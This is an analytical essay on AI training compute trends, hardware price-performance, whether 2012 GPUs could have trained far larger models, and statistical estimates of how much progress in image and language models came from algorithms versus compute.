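In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's graph and argued that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest run had doubled about ten times in the three years before 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To stay on the old trend, a run in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

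Lohn and Musser (2022) seem to contradict this in *AI and Compute*, the CSET report behind the 600,000-fold figure. They write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". But their own figures fit Lyzhov better. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about 600,000 times as much as AlexNet but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown nearly 600-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

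Both accounts can be right, because Lyzhov compared each record with the last one and Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with a fitted line. Their line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of that, which put it about eight months behind the trend. Extended back at the same rate, the line passes through about 35 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used 1,860, some 50 times more. Later systems needed years to catch up with AlphaGo Zero, so part of the apparent halt after 2018 is the effect of one unusually large project.

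The rest of the slowdown seems to be real. Epoch AI looked at every model that ranked among the ten largest when it appeared, excluding the two Go programs, and found that growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Including the Go programs lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold and makes the slowdown look sharper. Such choices change the date of the break and the growth rates before and after it, but some slowdown appears in all the better-fitting versions.

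### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

OpenAI compared the 300,000-fold rise with Moore's law, a doubling every two years, which would have produced only a 7-fold rise. That leaves a factor of about 43,000 to be explained by more chips, longer runs, specialised chips and higher spending.

The 7-fold improvement in OpenAI's comparison is only a proxy for the change in GPU price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* measured 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the FLOP per second a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models common in machine learning research, though researchers' growing preference for top GPUs may explain part of the difference. It was 2.95 years for the models with the best price-performance in each month. Over the 5.1 years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, these rates give improvements of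 4.2-fold, 5.5-fold and 3.3-fold. That leaves a factor of about 55,000 to 90,000 that better price-performance doesn't explain, somewhat more than OpenAI's comparison suggests. Better price-performance accounts for about two of the eighteen doublings in training compute.

These rates are for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Neural networks also train well with less precise numbers, and OpenAI counted operations equally at any precision, so chips that did more low-precision arithmetic raised its total in a way the price trend doesn't reflect. TPUs may also have cost Google less than GPUs of equal speed. Correcting for both effects would attribute some of the remainder to hardware instead of spending, but a few-fold correction would still leave most of it attributed to spending.

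OpenAI's printed examples allow a finer split, because they list the chips, the running time and the rated speed behind each estimate.

| System | Chips | Days | Rated speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 2 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 8 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.093 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 16 | 5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Xception (images) | 60 | 30 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
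| Neural Architecture Search | 800 | 28 | 4.2 | 31 |

From AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search, compute grew about 5,400-fold. The number of chips grew 400-fold, the running time 5-fold and the speed of each chip 2.7-fold. This comparison slightly overstates the contribution of chip numbers, because Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, and separate networks are easy to spread over many machines. But the other rows show the same pattern. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) also found, from a different set of papers, that much of the growth came from running models for longer on more machines. Their examples range from AlexNet, which used two GPUs, to a 2019 image recogniser that used about 1,000 TPUs for six days.

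Since 2018, growth in training compute has come more evenly from its sources. Epoch AI estimates that in the largest runs the number of chips has grown 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold.

OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. If AlexNet's two gaming cards cost about $500 each, then $5 million is a 5,000-fold rise in hardware spending. Multiplied by the 4.2-fold gain in price-performance, that accounts for a factor of about 21,000 in the roughly 300,000-fold growth in compute. The remaining factor of about 14 is left for longer runs, fuller use of each chip and cheaper specialised hardware. These numbers are crude. Carey quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo Zero's hardware, which other projects shared, cost up to $35 million.

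Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) applies the same reasoning to 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Training compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about fivefold. Price-performance grew by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and the cost of the final training run by about 0.5, so cheaper chips explain roughly a sixth of the growth in compute. The paper calculates costs by dividing each system's compute by the price-performance trend, with a fixed allowance for hardware lifetime and utilization, so they are not an independent check on that trend. An estimate based on the actual chips used, available for only 48 systems, gave similar cost growth of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year.

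### Which kind of overhang

The growth after 2012 fits overhang as room to scale much better than overhang as unused hardware. AlexNet already ran on GPUs, so the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs happened before the 300,000-fold rise began and contributed nothing to it. Thompson and colleagues put the whole gain from that switch at about 35-fold by 2012, far less than the growth that followed. TPUs and the faster GPUs of 2016 did not exist in 2012, so they could not have been sitting idle then. Sevilla and colleagues found a steeper slope from about 2010 but no visible jump of the kind one might expect if the field had moved all at once to chips it had neglected. They had only a handful of systems from those years, though, and could have missed one.

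The rest of the growth came from more chips and longer runs, which laboratories paid for mostly with money that they or their parent companies already had. Researchers had kept the cost of an experiment about constant for half a century, but after 2012 they let it rise.

It is harder to say how much of that room existed in 2012. Room to scale means that compute could grow quickly, but the rise took five years, and OpenAI attributed it mainly to "researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel" and being willing to pay for them. In 2012, a laboratory would have struggled to spend a million dollars usefully on a single network. The room seems to have opened gradually, as engineers learned to use larger groups of chips.

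Epoch AI suggests a version of the overhang account in which experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the available compute, so once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, or a little over 100 petaflop/s-days, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. This would explain both the speed of the rise and the timing of the slowdown. Epoch AI says it is not confident in the explanation, and other causes could produce the same curve, including a limit on what companies would pay for research that earned nothing.

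### What fast growth implies about progress

Many readers took OpenAI's graph as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner than expected. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel argued that it could equally well mean the opposite. Observers already knew roughly how far AI had come, so if compute had grown much faster than they thought, each doubling must have produced less progress than they thought. They should also expect the growth to end sooner, because compute was growing so much faster than chip prices were falling that spending would run into budget limits.

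Under the scaling law error = a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute, the estimated return on compute depends on how much compute grew. Suppose, for simplicity, that compute alone cuts the error on some test to a third of its starting value. If compute grew 7-fold, b is about 0.56, and another tenfold increase would cut the error by nearly three quarters. If compute grew 300,000-fold, b is only about 0.09, and the same tenfold increase would cut the error by less than a fifth. Real returns on ImageNet look more like the second case. Thompson and colleagues compared published models and estimated an exponent of 0.11, so halving the error would take roughly 500 times the computation. If better algorithms also helped, the return on compute alone was lower still.

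Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading should be the default, since rapidly growing research inputs are seen as a worrying sign in other sciences. He pointed to drug development, where spending has grown exponentially but the output of new drugs has not. He allowed for one exception. If AI needs some fixed amount of compute to match the human brain, faster growth would get it there sooner. Carey had calculated that, on a middling estimate of the brain's computing needs, simulating a person's first eighteen years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could defend every step of such an argument, and the estimates Carey drew on differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

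His argument also fits the overhang account of the 2010s fairly well. A laboratory can raise its budget from $1,000 to several million only once, and progress that depends on such a rise should slow when the money runs short. Carey calculated that companies could keep up OpenAI's rate for about four more years at most. Lohn and Musser calculated that if the old trend continued, the largest training run would cost more than the yearly output of the United States economy by 2026.

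Growth in compute did slow, but less than the argument implied. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated in November 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total rise of about 10,000-fold. The largest run with a public estimate in Epoch AI's records, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. Progress in capabilities has not faded as Garfinkel expected either. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, while models without that kind of training gained 6.

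The recent growth still comes mostly from higher spending, since training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. But it has continued into the chip shortage that Newman describes, so rapid growth in training compute does not by itself show an overhang. The largest runs of 2012 were unusual because they were so cheap that a company could make them a thousand times more expensive with little effect on its finances.

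## How large a model 2012 hardware could have trained

How much further a richer laboratory could have gone in 2012 depends on how many cards can usefully work on one model. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimated this limit for the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, and found that 16 million of them could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is about 200 million times the roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used to train AlexNet. The technology news site The Decoder reported the result under the headline *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*. A 2012 laboratory would also have needed billions of dollars, trillions of words of text and about a decade of research that nobody had done yet.

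### How the simulator works

Cards that share a training run have to keep exchanging partial results, and they may be idle while they wait. The simulator estimates the lost time using a model from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). The loss depends on how engineers split the work among the cards, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains the main methods for doing so.

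With data parallelism, each group of cards holds a complete copy of the network and processes different examples. The groups average their results before every adjustment of the weights. With pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few of the network's layers and passes its output to the card with the next layers. Later cards would stand idle while the first ones worked, so engineers feed the examples through in small portions. Tensor parallelism splits the weights of a single layer among several cards, which then have to combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications. It needs the most frequent communication, so engineers usually keep it inside one machine, where the links are fast. (A fourth method applies only to networks built from specialised sub-networks.)

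Large runs combine these methods. Training for the language model Falcon-180B used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Combining methods takes less traffic than using one method alone, because the number of GPUs is the product of all three splits, while each method's traffic grows at most in proportion to its own split.

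Given an amount of training compute, the simulator uses scaling laws to choose the size and shape of the network and the amount of training text. It then tries every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that finishes in time. Erdil and Besiroglu set the limit at the largest run in which the cards still reach 80 per cent of the speed a single card can sustain. They took most of the card's specifications from its datasheet and guessed the rest.

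| Input for the GTX 580 | Value | Marked as a guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 1.58 trillion FLOP per second | No |
| Share of rated speed one card can sustain | 85% | Yes |
| Memory | 3 GB | No |
| Speed of reading and writing that memory | 192 GB per second | No |
| Link between cards in an eight-card machine | 8 GB per second | No |
| Link between machines | 1 GB per second per card | No |
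| Delay per matrix multiplication | 22.5 microseconds | Yes |
| Delay per message between cards | 5 microseconds | Yes |

### Checking the result by hand

The best arrangement used 1,024-way data parallelism, 32-way pipeline parallelism and 512-way tensor parallelism, or 16.8 million cards. At 80 per cent of the sustained speed, three months (about 7.9 million seconds) of work comes to

16.8 × 10⁶ × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.85 × 0.8 × 7.9 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

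which agrees with the simulator's rounded figure. Almost all of the gap with AlexNet comes from the number of cards, which is 8.4 million times larger. The run is also about 17 times longer, and the cards work somewhat more efficiently.

The scaling law also gives the size of the network. It calls for about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, and training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Training compute is therefore about 120 × N², where N is the number of weights. With 10²⁶ FLOP, the network would have about 0.9 trillion weights and train on about 18 trillion tokens. Each of the 16,384 cards that hold one copy would store about 56 million weights, nearly as many as all of AlexNet.

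The published inputs also suggest that the limit comes mainly from the time spent averaging results between machines. The simulator's rule sets the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each weight update, at about 11 million tokens. Each card then needs about 2.7 seconds of arithmetic per step. Averaging the results of the 1,024 copies over the links between machines takes about another 0.9 seconds. About a quarter of each step is therefore lost, which is close to the loss that defines the limit. The guessed delays add less than a tenth of a second, so the result would change little even if the true delays were several times longer.

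The speed of those links matters more, and the assumed speed is reasonable for the time. Each machine in the cluster Coates and colleagues used in 2013 had a connection rated at 56 gigabits (7 GB) per second, which would have been enough for eight cards at the assumed rate.

Batch size is the least certain input. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph write that their scaling assumptions lack solid evidence. When they replaced their rule for batch size with a published one that allows larger batches, the limit for Nvidia's H100, a much newer chip, rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The figure for the GTX 580 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

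Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the simulated run. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), so three months is a fair assumption for a run of that size. Finishing it in that time would have taken about 3.4 million GTX 580s, which cost about $1 billion at Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $300 each. They estimate that GPT-4's own chips cost about $400 million. For equal compute, the difference in cost is therefore closer to two and a half times than the tenfold difference The Decoder reported.

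### Cards, power and text

Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately set cost aside, and their $5 billion covers only the GPUs. Buying 16 million of one expensive GPU model at the normal price would be hard. Newman put the industry's output about a decade later at close to 100 million GPUs a year of all kinds, so the order would have taken about a sixth of even that output. Lohn and Musser noted that excess demand during a later shortage had pushed GPU prices to two or three times retail. A similar rise would have brought the bill to $10 billion or $15 billion.

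With eight cards per machine, roughly the most that Coates and colleagues thought one server could handle, the run would have needed 2.1 million machines. Google's "cat" network had used a thousand machines. The GTX 580 is rated at about 244 watts, so the cards alone would have drawn about 4 gigawatts. Epoch AI describes plans for data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the 2012 cluster would have needed a site on the scale of the largest now planned. Using the cards already in gamers' homes would have avoided the building work, but home internet connections are far slower than the links the simulation assumes. Even recent training runs pooled over the internet have used only about a thousandth as much compute as centralised ones, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

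Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also left out hardware failures. They expect failures to be difficult but probably manageable in clusters of a million GPUs, and this cluster is 16 times larger.

Eighteen trillion tokens is roughly the text of 135 million books of 100,000 words each. The web was already large in 2012, but a laboratory would have had to collect and clean text on a scale nobody in machine learning had attempted. It could have trained the same network on less text, but it would have got a worse model for the compute it used.

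### What nobody yet knew how to do

Money could have solved some of these problems, but it could not have supplied the transformer (2017) or the rule of 20 tokens per weight (2022). The pipeline schedules in the simulator are also from later papers, published in 2021 and 2024. Without the scaling laws, a laboratory would also have had no good reason to believe that a $5 billion language model would work.

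Splitting a network over many cards was a research problem. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan, Adams and colleagues at Facebook trained AlexNet's design on up to four newer cards. Training took 10.5 days on one card. With data parallelism, it took 7 days on two cards and 7.2 on four. They had kept the batch at 256 images, so each of the four cards received only 64, too few to keep it busy. A mixture of methods cut the time to 4.8 days, 2.2 times as fast as one card.

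Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, did much better by using data parallelism for the early layers, which do most of the arithmetic but hold few weights, and splitting the last layers between cards. Eight cards then trained the network 6.2 times as fast as one. The gain depended on raising the batch from 128 images to 1,024, which increased the share of wrong first guesses from 42.3 to 43.3 per cent. Keeping small batches in the last layers cut that increase roughly in half. He warned that very big batches slow learning and worsen the final result, because each extra example adds less information about how to adjust the weights.

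According to OpenAI, this limit held back large runs between 2014 and 2016. Google still regularly used hundreds of GPUs on a single model, according to McCormick's (2016) notes on a 2015 talk about deep learning at the company. The batches of tens of thousands of images that OpenAI reported for image classification came later.

The limits of 2014 may partly reflect the tasks that researchers chose. Krizhevsky expected the loss of accuracy to be smaller on larger and more varied datasets, and the batch a network can use grows as the network improves. A laboratory with a much bigger dataset might have found in 2012 that it could use hundreds of cards. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes software that Google had already built to divide a network over thousands of machines, but it was for ordinary processors. Engineers would have had to develop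 a GPU version, and the 64-card cluster at Stanford shows that a small team could do so within about a year, at least for one kind of network.

### What $10 million would have bought

A budget of $10 million is a better test of the overhang than $5 billion. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the hardware for Google's cat network at about $1 million, so $10 million would have been extravagant but possible for a large company. That budget is also slightly more than OpenAI's estimate for the largest runs of 2018. Every row of the table except the first assumes that the cards run for three months at a third of their rated speed, the fraction OpenAI assumed for AlexNet. The assumed cost of an installed card is $1,000, which includes a rough allowance for its share of the computer, network and building.

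| GTX 580s running for three months | Cards | FLOP | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's limit, $5 billion for cards | 16.8 million | 1 × 10²⁶ | 200 million |
| $10 million, all spent on cards | 33,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 280,000 |
| $10 million, installed | 10,000 | 4 × 10²² | 80,000 |
| $1 million, installed | 1,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 8,000 |
| As many cards as the 2013 Stanford cluster | 64 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 500 |

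A realistic budget makes the simulated gap about 2,500 times smaller, but the gap is still 80,000-fold. If the whole budget were spent on cards, the gap would nearly equal the 300,000-fold growth in compute that took until 2017. On arithmetic alone, the hardware of 2012 was therefore close to sufficient for all of that growth. This is the best evidence for an overhang in the simulation, and it does not depend on the implausible parts of the 16-million-card run.

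10,000 cards would have had to work on one network, but the best published speed-up for AlexNet's design was sixfold on eight cards. With the parallel methods of 2013, the usable gap was probably closer to 500-fold, at a cost of less than $100,000. A richer laboratory could have used its other cards to train separate networks, which need no fast links between them. But averaging five networks had cut AlexNet's error by less than two percentage points, so the extra spending would have brought little improvement.

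Even the 500-fold increase in compute would at best have roughly halved the error on ImageNet, by Thompson and colleagues' estimate.

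## Statistical estimates of the share due to algorithms

By 2015 the best ImageNet networks made well under half as many errors as AlexNet. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, even a 500-fold increase in compute would not produce that much improvement, so better methods must have supplied part of the gain. Several groups have used published results to estimate the share due to algorithms. They attribute more of the gains in image recognition in the early 2010s to algorithms than to compute, but more of the gains in language models to compute, with wide margins of error in both cases.

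### Compute as a yardstick

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a 2018 method matches a 2012 method's performance with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has grown tenfold. The older method needs ten times as much compute as the newer one to perform equally well, and researchers call that factor the newer method's compute-equivalent gain. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares measuring efficiency to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

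Researchers estimate the gain from algorithms in two ways. One is to fix a target, such as AlexNet's accuracy, and track how the least compute used to reach it falls over the years. The other is to collect the compute, date and test score of many published models and fit an equation that predicts the score from compute and date. The date stands in for algorithms, so any improvement not explained by compute counts as algorithmic progress, whether it came from a new network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data.

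### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares networks by the compute needed to train them to a fixed accuracy. The two OpenAI researchers retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly with public code, and counted the training FLOP each network needed to match their copy of AlexNet. That copy had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of the test images.

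By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same seven years. These are the networks that held the efficiency record at some point, with their savings relative to AlexNet:

| Network | Saving in passes through the images | Saving in FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
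| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

EfficientNet-b0 needed four passes through the images, compared with AlexNet's 90. Hernandez and Brown credit several changes, including batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and layers with fewer connections. They ran only a few experiments to isolate these causes. Their total also covers only the final training run, so it excludes the automated search over many candidate networks that EfficientNet's designers used to find one that needed less compute.

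The 44-fold estimate depends on choices in the measurement. With standard training schedules, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy only at the 31st pass through the training data, when the schedule sharply cut the size of weight adjustments. Smoother schedules often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Another bias makes the estimate too low, because engineers had tuned AlexNet for this level of accuracy but its successors for higher ones. A harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, gave almost the same doubling time for efficiency, 17 months. Efficiency improved faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 network with 61 times less compute.

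Hernandez and Brown were more concerned that a fixed target measures only the progress made after someone first reaches it, which leaves out the algorithms that made the result possible. For example, they said that a scaled-up DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo. A measurement that started from AlphaGo would miss that saving. They thought such first achievements might represent a 100-fold gain or more, so the 44-fold estimate could greatly understate progress in image recognition. This concern applies less to AlexNet than to Go, because AlexNet was largely an enlarged version of a 1990s design.

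Hernandez and Brown (2020) also multiplied the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency through 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute to estimate that "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper.

### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation instead. They extended the collection of ImageNet results that Thompson and colleagues had assembled and used the scores in the original papers, with no retraining. With their estimates filled in, the equation is:

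accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images ÷ AlexNet's images)

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, C is effective compute, and D is effective data. For AlexNet, every term except the constants disappears, and the equation gives 0.71 × 0.86 = 0.61, close to the actual accuracy of about 63 per cent.

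With the coefficients in C, a year of new methods adds 0.159 and a doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of new methods therefore adds as much as about one and a half doublings of compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

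To divide the credit between compute and algorithms they used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. The difficulty is that the gain from extra compute depends on whether the new methods are already in place. Their equation can supply a small example. Suppose that compute rises 500-fold, about as much as a laboratory of 2012 could probably have used on one network, and that methods advance from those of 2012 to those of 2018, while the training images stay the same. The equation then predicts these accuracies:

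| | AlexNet's compute | 500 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 61% | 74% |
| Methods of 2018 | 75% | 82% |

If compute rises first, it adds 13 points and the new algorithms then add 8. If the algorithms change first, they add 14 points and compute then adds 7. The Shapley value of each factor is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 10 points for compute and 11 for algorithms. With three factors, the average is over six orders.

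The 74 per cent figure is the most relevant to the overhang because it estimates what the methods of 2012 could have done with the hardware of 2012. It implies that the error would have fallen by a third, from 39 to 26 per cent, whereas the exponent from Thompson and colleagues implies that it would have halved. The figure is only a prediction, since nobody published a network that combined AlexNet's methods with 500 times its compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the equation may not hold far from the data they fitted.

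Their own Shapley values compare well-known networks:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNeXt-101 (2016) | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | BiT-L (2019) | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2016) | BiT-L (2019) | 25% | 50% | 25% |

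Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress over the decade as a whole. In the first four years after AlexNet, while researchers were still training on the same 1.2 million images, algorithms accounted for about two thirds of the progress. After that, compute and data accounted for most of it.

The early figures are poor evidence about the 300,000-fold rise in compute, because image classifiers accounted for little of it. Xception, the largest image classifier among OpenAI's listed examples, used only about 900 times AlexNet's compute. Estimates also tend to attribute a smaller share of the improvement between two networks to a factor that grew less, however much further growth in it might have helped.

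A halving time of nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed the difference to the choice of accuracy target. An old method can reach a low target with extra compute, which makes new methods look unimportant, but it may never reach a high target however much compute it uses. In their calculations, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy to 0.7 months at 88 per cent. But AlexNet's accuracy is near the low end of that range, and 7.7 months is about half of 16, so the choice of target cannot account for the gap.

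They also suggested that retrained networks had benefited from faster GPU software, which would make old methods look better than they were. This is not convincing either, because faster software shortens the running time without changing the number of operations, and both groups mainly counted operations. The two results may not conflict, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

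### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to text. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. About 231 had enough information to use. The researchers measured each model by its loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts the next word, and fitted an equation of this form:

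loss = A ÷ (N × p)ᵃ + B ÷ (D × q)ᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The factors p and q represent better algorithms and grow exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the combined growth of p and q gives the growth in efficiency. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

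The first version of the paper put the halving time at 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues reported 7.5 months across their main equations, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Their best-known number comes from extending that rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023:

108 months ÷ 7.5 months ≈ 14.4 doublings, and 2¹⁴·⁴ ≈ 22,000

Over the same years, they estimated, the compute of actual training runs had grown about a million-fold.

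The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and it is fragile because small differences in the rate compound. Over nine years, a halving time of 22.5 months would give a gain of about 28-fold, while one of 1.7 months would give an implausible gain of about 10¹⁹. Ho and colleagues wrote that they were sceptical of the fast end of the interval, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. When they compared models of similar quality directly, mostly from 2019 onwards, they found a halving time of between 11 and 17 months. If that pace had held for nine years, the total gain would have been between 90-fold and 600-fold.

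They also calculated Shapley values, which they offered only as illustrations. The oldest model was a 2012 recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one word at a time. Better algorithms accounted for 44 per cent of the improvement from that model to a 2016 LSTM, an improved recurrent design. From the RNN to a 2018 transformer, algorithms accounted for 32 per cent, and larger networks and more text accounted for the rest. From the 2018 transformer to GPT-3, the algorithmic share was 7 per cent. The share due to algorithms therefore fell over time in language models, as it did on ImageNet, but it started lower.

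The method is crude, as one of these results shows. It attributes only 18 per cent of the improvement between the 2016 LSTM and the 2018 transformer to algorithms, although the transformer was the most important new design of the decade. The equation includes a model's date but not its design, so it gives the transformer two years of average progress, as it would any other model published then. In a separate fit that marked which models were transformers, Ho and colleagues estimated that the design gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, with an interval of 4 to 35. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving on translation, which is above that range.

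### Whitfill's objection

An equation in which algorithmic quality depends only on the date assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is implausible and can distort the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller tests.

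The distortion could go either way. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes gains from algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with excellent algorithms use only the modest amount of data they need to lead the field, it overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill tested the size of the effect on simulated models, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated a rate of 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the quality of algorithms and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

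Whitfill found some evidence that Ho and colleagues' regression may overstate the rate of algorithmic progress. The regression gave an exponent (b in the equation above) of about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary only the data give about 0.37. If selection caused the whole gap, the regression would overstate the rate about ninefold.

This correction is much larger than it sounds because the factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, which compounds. Dividing the rate by nine reduces the total from 22,000 to 22,000^(1/9), or about 3, whereas a tenfold cut in the total would leave 2,200. Threefold progress in nine years is hard to reconcile with a 61-fold saving on translation in three years.

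Whitfill presented the factor as a first-pass estimate and noted that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that the experimenters' equation includes a floor, a minimum loss that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation does not. Leaving out the floor shrinks the measured effects of data and of the date in the same proportion, so the exponent falls but the rate of progress hardly changes. Ho and colleagues had found that adding a floor made no practical difference to their doubling times. The missing floor probably explains part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04, though perhaps not all of it.

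The general objection holds even if the factor of nine is wrong. Anson Ho, the language model study's lead author, conceded this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Faster estimates for recent models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly solved the problem. Benchmarks soon become too easy to tell good models apart, so the team used overlapping results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained each family at several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family show the effect of compute alone.

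On average across Meta's model families, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute). Among leading models, it also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what their compute explained. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6-fold. The estimate varies widely by family. Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and including statistical uncertainty, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that compute has the same effect in other developers' models as in Meta's.

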